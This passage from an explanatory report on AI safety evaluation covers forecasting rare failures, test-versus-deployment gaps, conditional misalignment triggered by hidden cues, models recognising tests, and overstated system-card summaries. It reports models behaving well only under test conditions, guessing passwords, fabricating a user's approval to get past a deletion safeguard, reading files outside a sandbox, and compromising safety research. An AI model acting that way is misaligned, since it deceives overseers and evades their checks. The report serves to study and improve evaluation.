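On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of p by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, or a risk of about 1.7%. Testing the original 1,000 queries with one reply each would probably have found no failures.

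Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They measured the probability that each of several Claude models would reply with one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

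Some forecasts missed by a lot, though. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error made little absolute difference. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

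The probability of one exact sentence takes little compute to calculate, but a model can give users the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per query and checked whether each contained a key term. The method's average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Three-quarters of the time, it correctly predicted whether more than half of the replies to the worst query would contain the key term.

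The forecast assumes that the highest scores keep following the line far beyond the test, and that the test queries come from the same source as the deployment queries. Jones and colleagues support the straight line with *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, which shows that many distributions have tails of this shape. Many of their own plots followed the line, but not all. They tested the method on deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

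### Later tests of the forecasts

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on the 7,725 rewritten queries from their study of wording. Their risk estimates for 30% of the queries reliably predicted the chance that the highest risk among the rest would exceed a given level. This was an easier test because it extrapolated to only about 2.3 times as many queries. They also split the queries at random, so almost every query in the larger group had close paraphrases in the smaller one. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but not for unfamiliar requests.

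Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method of Jones and colleagues performed much worse on real user prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

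They explain how a rare kind of prompt can cause such errors. In an experiment they built to show this, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the worst prompt in deployment lies far above it. Drawing the line differently would not help, because scores on ordinary prompts may carry almost no information about scores on the attacks. The original experiments may have gone better because Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, which probably made them more uniform than real users' queries.

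The forecast isn't reliably cautious either. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random variation in the test usually makes it too high. But a rare kind of prompt makes it too low, and the curvature of the tail can shift it either way. The size of these errors depends on the model, so accurate forecasts for one model don't guarantee accurate forecasts for another.

Their solution is to train the model until the forecast is accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks much less likely. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked 8,064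 longer replies from each of their 4-billion-parameter models and found that the original leaked the password in 388 and the trained one in none.

Another approach avoids extrapolation by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies it to replies that run far too long. The method finds a reply length that about one prompt in ten exceeds, then searches among those prompts for a greater length that one in ten of them exceeds, and so on. Five steps reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. The researchers tested it on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to the models' internals. It works for reply length because every reply has a length, which can be used to measure the search's progress. For sabotage or dangerous instructions, an evaluator would first need a score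 that rises as the model gets closer to failing.

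## Behaviour on test prompts and behaviour in other conditions

The rule of three and the forecasts built on it assume that test prompts come from the same source as the requests the claim is about, which is rarely true. Evaluators write or collect prompts for a purpose, and users then send different requests, through different products, with different text around them. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), safety benchmarks make the "silent assumption" that behaviour under test conditions is a reliable proxy for behaviour in deployment.

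### What a test implies about other prompts

Let Q be the distribution that the test prompts come from, and P the distribution of requests in deployment. Kaur gives a short argument about the two, which has four steps:

1. A test with few or no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate over Q.
2. The claim someone wants to make is about the failure rate over P.
3. A model can have a failure rate near 0% over Q and near 100% over P.
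4. The test therefore puts no limit on the failure rate over P, unless a further assumption links P to Q.

Only the third step needs a proof. Suppose a model fails on every prompt in some set A and on no others. Its failure rate is the share of prompts that belong to A, which is Q(A) under the test distribution Q and P(A) under the deployment distribution P. Q(A) can be tiny while P(A) is close to 1. For example, suppose the model fails whenever a request includes source code, and only one in 100,000 prompts from Q does. A test of 520 prompts from Q has a 99.5% chance of containing no code, in which case the model passes. In a programming tool, where nearly every request includes code, the same model nearly always fails. Testing more prompts from Q would tighten the limit on the failure rate under Q but would not limit the failure rate under P.

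This is an argument about what follows from the test result, and it doesn't make such a model likely. But it does help to show how much a linking assumption has to supply. If no kind of request is more than B times as common in deployment as in the test, then

failure rate over P ≤ B × failure rate over Q

A clean run of 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% over Q. With B = 10, the bound for deployment is 5.7%, and with B = 175 it exceeds 100% and is useless. If deployment includes a kind of request that the test lacks entirely, no value of B is large enough. The evaluator then has to assume that the model responds to the missing requests as it does to those in the test. This is an assumption about the model, not its users, and Kaur lists the two kinds of assumption as separate conditions, alongside a large enough sample. A model that has learned to refuse certain phrasings may do well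 on a representative set of today's requests but still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or into code.

Kaur also measured how far the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are from 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by shared words and 0.19 by meaning. Their average similarity to the real queries was 0.057 by shared words and 0.055 by meaning. By two other measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so good results on one are not strong evidence of good results on the other.

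The real queries came from ordinary use, however, so a list of harmful requests ought to look different from them. Kaur acknowledges that such a list could differ from everyday traffic and still resemble what attackers send. Nobody can check this at scale, because there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the present benchmarks.

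Test prompts can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a set of difficult conversations built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Models that misbehave only in familiar surroundings

In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour tends to behave badly in unrelated situations too. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

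Developers have several remedies for bad behaviour learned in training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three of them remove the behaviour or only hide it from standard tests. The first mixes the bad training data with a larger amount of good data. The second trains the model on good data afterwards. The third, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behaviour look requested or acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit.

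The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and the researchers sampled 100 answers to each. They then repeated the test with a cue from the training data. For models trained on recipes that put poison in fish dishes, they reworded the questions to be about the sea, for example by asking how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. For models trained on insecure code, they kept the questions and added a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string. The last row of the table covers a variant of the third remedy, in which users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. The cue for this variant was a note that the answer was for a class.

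| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chats | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
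| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chats | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The mixed-data results come closest to Kaur's construction. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code would pass the standard test however many answers the evaluators sampled. The coding cue would add about 0.2 percentage points to a product's overall rate of misaligned answers if it appeared in 1% of conversations, and the rate would be about 22% if it appeared in all of them. A second standard test might not have helped, since the GPT-4o model trained on fish recipes did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

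Inoculation prompting produced the least predictable cues. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small number of answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Asked for its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Seven of ten models trained with inoculation did so in at most 1% of replies. But when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt ("When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character"), the rate rose to nearly 100%. The rate was also substantial when they gave the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training runs. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only instructions very similar to it brought the persona back.

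Two changes that made training closer to developers' practice reduced the effect. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact training instruction 21.6% of the time when it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% when it had learned from its own. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, in the same way. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included step-by-step reasoning.

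Dubiński and colleagues explain these results by splitting what a model learns into a general tendency and tendencies tied to particular contexts. The remedies mostly weaken the general tendency, which standard questions measure. But the remedies also often lower the rate when the cue is present.

The evidence is stronger for some remedies than for others. The 0.41% in the table is about ten answers in 2,400, so training on harmless chats afterwards removed most of the problem even with the cue. The effect of legitimate requests for insecure code almost disappeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. The experiments were also small and used deliberately bad data, and the researchers knew which cues to try. They did not test reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily, but they cite earlier work by Anthropic researchers on a realistic reinforcement learning set-up. In that work, safety training on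 chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

Anthropic found a milder case of context-dependent behaviour in a current model. Some of the computer tasks used to train Claude Mythos 5.1 showed a login screen without supplying a password, and so rewarded guessing. Anthropic then built an evaluation from other simulated computers with the same obstacle. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the credentials in every run, as did all the other production Claude models in the comparison. Across the model's whole training mix, an automated classifier flagged credential misuse in only 0.43% of episodes. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the classifier counts only clear-cut cases. Still, someone who knew only the 0.43% figure would not expect the model to guess passwords in every run of the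 evaluation.

### Swapping the parts of a benchmark

A result on one benchmark may not carry over even to another on the same subject. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five benchmarks that all take their harm categories from AI providers' usage policies, so a reader could easily treat them as interchangeable. Their 25 combinations of prompts and judging methods show how much each contributes to a score.

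A model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across judging methods when the prompts were held fixed, and 9.9 points across prompts when the judging method was held fixed. The judging method mattered more for eight of the 13 models, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat as suggestive, given the small sample. A judging method includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for "unsafe", and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

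Similar scores can therefore be a coincidence. In their original forms, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT gave almost the same average unsafe score, 0.20 and 0.21. But StrongREJECT's method marked about 45% of the ForbiddenQuestions responses unsafe, while JailbreakBench's marked 12%. Results from JailbreakBench's method, which requires specific harmful details, varied least across prompt sets. HarmEval's prompts, which its creators had filtered for toxic wording, produced the most disagreement among judges.

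The choice of benchmark matters more for some decisions than for others. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same places in most versions, so almost any version would do for avoiding the worst model. In the middle of the ranking, a model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. Two benchmarks could therefore rank a pair of middling models in opposite orders, which matters to someone choosing between them.

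Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the kind of harm. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation was only 0.29 for privacy and 0.37 for political campaigning. Within a single benchmark, the privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other harms. A model's privacy result therefore predicts its results on the rest of that benchmark better than its results on another benchmark's privacy prompts. The benchmarks may include different kinds of request under the same label, which could explain part of the disagreement. Citing one benchmark's privacy score as evidence about privacy in general would still be a mistake.

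Results on a fixed set of known attacks may also not hold against attackers who adapt to the model. Anthropic warns in its Fable 5.1 system card that fixed attack sets can give "a false sense of security".

### Models that recognise tests

In Kaur's construction, the set A could be everything that doesn't look like a test. A model that behaved well only when it recognised an evaluation would then have a failure rate near zero over Q and a high one over P, even if the evaluators had copied the topics and wording of real requests.

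Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. The models had a 76% to 89% chance of rating a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing would give 50%. Because the researchers asked directly, these results measure only whether models can make the distinction. A model may never consider whether it is being tested unless asked, or may consider it and behave the same.

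System cards from 2026 contain evidence that models can recognise tests unprompted. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The model behaved well in a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, but the tool's output described the conversation as a graded exercise, though nobody had mentioned grading. In other transcripts, the model apparently took the situation to be fake and complied with a request it should have refused. Recognition can therefore make test results either too optimistic or too pessimistic. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of these transcripts as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

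The outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", the news site Transformer reported. The model may still be as well behaved as the tests suggest.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test has little effect on how models behave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on what they believed about being observed. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and a small average effect across models is weak evidence that the effect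 will be small in a new one.

### What makes a linking assumption reasonable

Every test has to generalise to cases it did not include. Doctors apply the results of a medical trial to patients who were not in it. They can do this because they have independent reasons to expect a drug to work similarly in similar bodies, and they know many of the exceptions, such as kidney disease or pregnancy.

A language model can behave differently in testing and in deployment, even though it is the same model. For the models trained on insecure code, a formatting instruction was enough to change their behaviour. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence that a model behaves alike in both settings, and they have several ways to get it.

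Evaluators can test in varied contexts, preferably drawn from real use. If an evaluator samples 300 contexts at random from a product's traffic, tests each thoroughly and finds no failures, the rule of three implies that contexts in which the model fails make up no more than about 1% of that traffic. Contexts that the evaluator made up would not support this limit, because nobody knows how much of the traffic they represent. They are still worth testing, particularly if the evaluator knows what was in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone without that knowledge is unlikely to guess the right cues, which puts outside evaluators at a disadvantage.

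In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence about coding work like that of OpenAI's staff, but weaker evidence about other uses, such as a teenager using the chatbot at home. A related method, Deployment Simulation, tests new models on real, anonymised user conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. OpenAI reports that the method also exposed blind spots in traditional evaluations and made models less likely to detect that they were in a test. However, old conversations can't include uses that people invent after the release, and predicting a trend correctly is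 a weaker result than predicting a failure rate correctly.

Held-out prompts, which developers keep out of training, help rule out that a model has only learned the test. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, half of the attacks came from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain such prompts under controlled access, since public ones stop being useful once developers train on them. But new prompts are not enough if their context is the usual one. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the standard questions were not in the bad training data either, and the models passed them.

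Monitoring real use is the most direct check, because it observes P itself. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a made-up quotation from the user. Outside testers can also find things that a developer's own tests miss. One of Anthropic's partners saw the model read files outside its test environment once in thousands of trials. Anthropic rates the incident as minor, but notes that its internal evaluations had not caught this case or the recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

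A monitor detects only the failures it can recognise, and monitoring of public use starts after release, when the developer has already made its safety claim. The results can still support the developer's next claim. If a developer publishes the failure rates predicted from its tests for several models alongside the rates later found by monitoring, readers can see how large the prediction errors usually are. Small errors would justify more confidence in the same tests for the next model, provided that the model has similar uses and is not much better than its predecessors at recognising a test.

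## How stronger claims enter published reports

Evaluators usually write up the results, someone summarizes them, a company cites them to justify a release, and journalists and researchers repeat the version they have read. The claim can grow stronger at any of these steps. In most of the documented cases, nobody disputes the original numbers. The claim becomes too strong when someone repeats them without the conditions of the test.

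### An accuracy figure in an advertisement

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged that claim. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on academic and other text and published the results. Workado did not test the tool under its own customers' conditions. It based its claim on the students' 98.3% accuracy rate for academic text, but promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, including text from AI systems that the students had not used in training.

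The wording changed again when the FTC explained the case to the public, first in its April 2025 press release announcing a proposed settlement, and then in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025).

| Where | Wording | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Workado's website | "can predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated" | Accuracy on academic text only |
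| FTC complaint | detected AI-generated text "merely 53.2% of the time" | The share of non-academic AI text that the model caught |
| FTC press release | "the accuracy rate on general-purpose content was just 53 percent" | The same share, now worded as accuracy on all everyday text |
| FTC analysis | classified "non-academic AI-generated text with around 53 percent accuracy" | The same share, worded correctly |

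The FTC's press release made a smaller version of the mistake it was penalising, by treating 53.2% as the model's overall accuracy. That figure covers only AI-written texts. Accuracy also counts human-written texts that were correctly classified, and on a mix of the two the students' best result was 74.5%. An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But if both figures came from one test with equal numbers of each kind, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human-written texts, while a coin toss would have flagged half. The FTC's complaint had limited the comparison to customers who only want to know whether their AI-written copy would be detected. The case against Workado doesn't depend on this mistake, since 74.5% is also far below the claimed 98%.

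Workado also advertised the tool as "trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more", which the FTC alleges was untrue. A customer who believed this would have had reason to expect the same accuracy on everyday text, so the statement supplied the assumption needed to link the test result to the broader claim. The FTC charged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence for it at the time. It did not allege intent to deceive, and Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

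The FTC's August 2025 *Decision and Order* requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about how well its detectors work. Workado must also keep documents explaining why its test data suit the expected uses, so it must in effect write down the linking assumption. Customers will not necessarily see these documents. The FTC's analysis of the proposed order described a requirement to post a statement of the evidence online, but the final order does not include it. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims already addressed the conduct. The order applies to one company and one kind of product, so it sets no standard for system cards.

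### From the results to the summary

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and many readers will stop after the four-page summary at the front. One sentence in that summary omits a qualification that appears later in the card. It concerns a test in which Anthropic gave several models control of a computer in a closed environment and asked them to carry out 112 harmful tasks, such as unauthorised surveillance. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the tasks and Opus 5 refused 93.75%, so Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse more than twice as many as Opus 5. In the section on this test, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1's rate comparable to those of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, "though results were below Opus 5". In the summary, it wrote that the model refused such requests "at rates comparable to recent Claude models", without the exception for Opus 5.

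The summary sentence is defensible because it also covers malicious coding requests, which Mythos 5.1 refused more often than Opus 5 did. The gap in computer use is also close to what chance could produce, since the test had only 112 tasks. But a company choosing a model to operate its computers would conclude from the summary that the two are about equally safe, although Opus 5 did better on the one test of that use.

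Simula, a Norwegian research institute, made a broader charge about the previous card, which Anthropic published in June 2026 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published that July, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concluded that Anthropic had reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and it named three: worse handling of self-harm, weaker resistance to prompt injection, and a greater tendency to compromise safety research. The card supports the charge more for some of these than for others.

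Anthropic began the paragraph of its summary that covers self-harm with the reassuring statement that the models "perform similarly to our previous models", but disclosed a decline two sentences later. It reported "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and added that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them.

The summary gives a more favourable impression of resistance to prompt injection than Simula's finding does. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to two earlier models, then highlighted its best result, a record low attack rate on an outside benchmark. Both statements could be true even if Mythos 5 did worse than the earlier models on other tests. Anthropic's September summary for Fable 5.1 similarly highlights the outside benchmark and omits a coding test, described earlier, in which attacks succeeded more often than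 against Opus 5. Anthropic attributes that gap to the fallback model.

The charge is strongest for safety research. According to Simula, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic gave AISI's testing its own section in the card but left this finding out of the summary, which described the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". The two statements can both be true, because the summary describes an average over many kinds of behaviour and AISI measured one. But someone who read only the summary would not learn that this behaviour had got worse.

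Simula's account also has weaknesses. "Seven times" could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, and Simula's article doesn't give the underlying rates. The article describes compromising safety research as working against attempts to test the model's "own behaviour", but in the AISI suites described earlier, only some of the research the model had to carry out threatened the model itself. If the June result came from a similar test, the measurement doesn't fully support Simula's explanation. Simula also criticised a safeguard that reduced the model's performance without notifying users. Anthropic had described this safeguard in the original card, and by 11 June it had replaced it with a switch to an older model.

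The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regard the problem as industry-wide. They also credit Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how models compare and about test questions that leaked into training data. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic has since declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, so AISI could not check in advance whether the successor had the same problem.

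### From scores to a release decision

Developers also test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests measure what the model achieved with the tools, instructions and number of attempts it had. To claim from a low score that the model can't do something dangerous, a developer has to assume that the testers got close to the model's best performance and that a dangerous model would have scored higher.

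In mid-2025, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices examined how three developers made this connection. The title gives its conclusion: AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. On biological weapons, it objected to these judgements:

| Developer and model | Judgement | Published results | What AI Lab Watch found missing |
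|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | "on the cusp of" meaningfully helping novices, so not yet high risk | At or above the level of human experts on three tests, and close to the maximum on a fourth | Why these results don't already show the ability |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | does not "consistently or completely" help with the key steps | Six multiple-choice tests | Any comparison with people, or a result that would change the judgement |
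| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | "below the thresholds of concern" | Many tests, several with thresholds | What most thresholds mean, and which tests decided the matter |

AI Lab Watch also gave examples of how much the test set-up can affect scores. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. On part of another such test, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next, while METR, an independent evaluator, measured 0.51 for the older version. The gap between the two evaluators' scores was therefore ten times the gap between the two versions' scores. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. AI Lab Watch assumed that Anthropic's testing had brought out less of the model's ability, but could not confirm this. It acknowledged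 that it had cherry-picked these examples because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis.

The companies give some reasons for not naming a decisive score. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, reports that under OpenAI's risk framework, the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by weighing all the available evidence and the quality of the methods. OpenAI also treats the result of any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't specify in advance exactly which evaluations will settle the question, and commits instead to making a strong argument for safety. These are reasonable grounds for not setting a fixed pass mark, but they don't answer the complaint about o3, because a judgement based on all the evidence still needs an explanation of why expert-level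 scores did not count against it.

Without these explanations, the claims are unsupported, but they may still be true. AI Lab Watch gives an example from Meta, which concluded from its tests that a model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. When other researchers repeated them with a better set-up, performance on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. According to AI Lab Watch, Meta's conclusion was still correct, but its reasoning was wrong. The gaps also don't show that anyone meant to mislead. A developer might omit its reasoning because it has none, because the details would help an attacker, or because nobody thought to write it down, and the published reports would look the same in each case.

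Anthropic's claims about biological weapons have since become more cautious. In both the June and the September 2026 cards, it treats its strongest models as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It still claims that they can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The definition makes clear which ability is in dispute, but Anthropic's summary doesn't specify what result would show that a model has it.

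Others dropped some of this caution when they reported it. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary of the June release, reported Anthropic's position as being that the model "cannot substitute for human expertise" in developing such weapons. The article kept a different hedge, that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for this purpose. A reader would therefore be more certain about the greater danger than about the lesser one, although Anthropic had expressed doubt about both.

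A risk label can exaggerate danger as well as safety. Samadi's main example is the GPT-4o system card, in which OpenAI compared the model's persuasiveness with that of human writers and speakers. Under thresholds set in advance, the model's voice was low risk, while its text "marginally" crossed from low to medium. OpenAI's scorecard gave persuasion a single rating of "Medium". Rating a model by its riskier form of output is a sensible rule for choosing safeguards, and OpenAI explained the difference just below the label. But as a description of GPT-4o's persuasiveness, the label is too strong for voice and leaves out how narrowly text crossed the threshold. Samadi doesn't accuse OpenAI of anything, but argues that ordinary readers may repeat the rating without the qualification.

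### How often the details are missing

A few reviews indicate how common the underlying omissions are, although none counted overstated claims. In a January 2026 review of 210 AI safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, 68% test only single exchanges with a model, and 81% cover only known risks defined in advance. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those base the distinction on prior research, industry standards or usage policies. Yu and colleagues criticise HarmBench, for example, for reporting one attack success rate across very different kinds of harm.

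These figures describe the tests, and a simple test can support a suitably modest claim. But a developer who uses such a benchmark can't determine from the result how severe the failures were or how the model behaves in longer conversations, no matter how carefully they word it. The review also counts every benchmark equally, so the percentages don't show how often developers cite each kind of benchmark.

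Comparisons between models often lack basic statistics. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. For the other 84%, readers need the sample sizes to work out whether a difference could be due to chance.

In a preliminary review of nine developer documents from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested. This appears to be the Claude 2 result discussed earlier, which lacks the rate per response. None of the nine documents gave enough information about how far the results depended on one another. Reporting has since improved in places. For the computer-use test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published both the refusal rate and the number of tasks, so readers can calculate that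 the model refused 96 of 112.

### When developers hold back a conclusion

Anthropic declined to draw a strong conclusion from one of its most striking results for Mythos 5.1. Its framework for harmful manipulation has two tiers. A model reaches the second if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and can exploit people's trust and change their beliefs without their noticing. To test this, Anthropic placed a version of the model with reduced safety training on simulated social media platforms that banned accounts and limited posting. The model had to run two campaigns over several weeks of simulated time, one to discourage a candidate's voters and the other to inflame social divisions. At the highest difficulty, its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5.

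These scores fall within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier, but it classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes well between abilities near the threshold. The test also used Claude to simulate the targets, so their reactions can't establish whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their new beliefs. Anthropic gave both reasons in the executive summary and the detailed section, so readers of either get the same claim.

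Restraint of this kind can also suit the developer, since Anthropic declined to conclude that its model had reached a dangerous level. The evidence does not support the opposite claim, that the model is below the second tier, any better. A near-maximum score does not show how much more the model could do, and real people might be easier to manipulate than simulated ones. Anthropic did not make that claim, and it reports that the fully trained models refused both tasks and that it is strengthening its safeguards while it builds a more realistic test. OpenAI went further in 2025, when it judged that o3, which had similarly high scores, had not yet reached the danger threshold.

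In the same September summary, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It said that recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The summary in the June card had also given the risk as "low" for 16 days, until Anthropic corrected it to match the "very low" in the detailed section. That error made the model look riskier than Anthropic believed it was, so a mismatch between a summary and its evidence can be simple carelessness. Anyone who compares the uncorrected June summary with September's will find "low" in both and may conclude that the estimate had not changed.

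## How to find the gap and word the claim

Whoever writes a safety claim can usually check it before publication, because they already have the sentence, the test and the results. The check has six steps.

1. Write out the claim in full, with every "every", "any" and "when" that it implies.
2. Write out the measured property in the same form.
3. Describe a system that would pass the test and still break the claim.
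4. Name the linking assumption that rules this system out.
5. Look for evidence for that assumption.
6. Measure the stronger property, compute the bound that the data allow, or weaken the sentence.

### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to a pharmacy chain that wants to run it on its website without a pharmacist checking the replies. For the safety test, pharmacists write 600 questions in English about how much of a medicine to take, 50 for each of 12 groups of medicines. The developer sends each question once, as the first message of a conversation, with random sampling turned off. Another language model compares each reply with the maximum adult dose in a reference book and finds none above it. In a separate test, pharmacists rate 184 of 200 answers to general questions as helpful. The developer tells the chain that "the assistant gives safe and helpful advice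 about doses."

In full, the claim is that whenever a customer on the website asks about a dose, in any language and at any point in a conversation, every reply is helpful and stays within the safe limit for that customer. If the developer meant only that unsafe replies are rare, they need to include a number for how rare.

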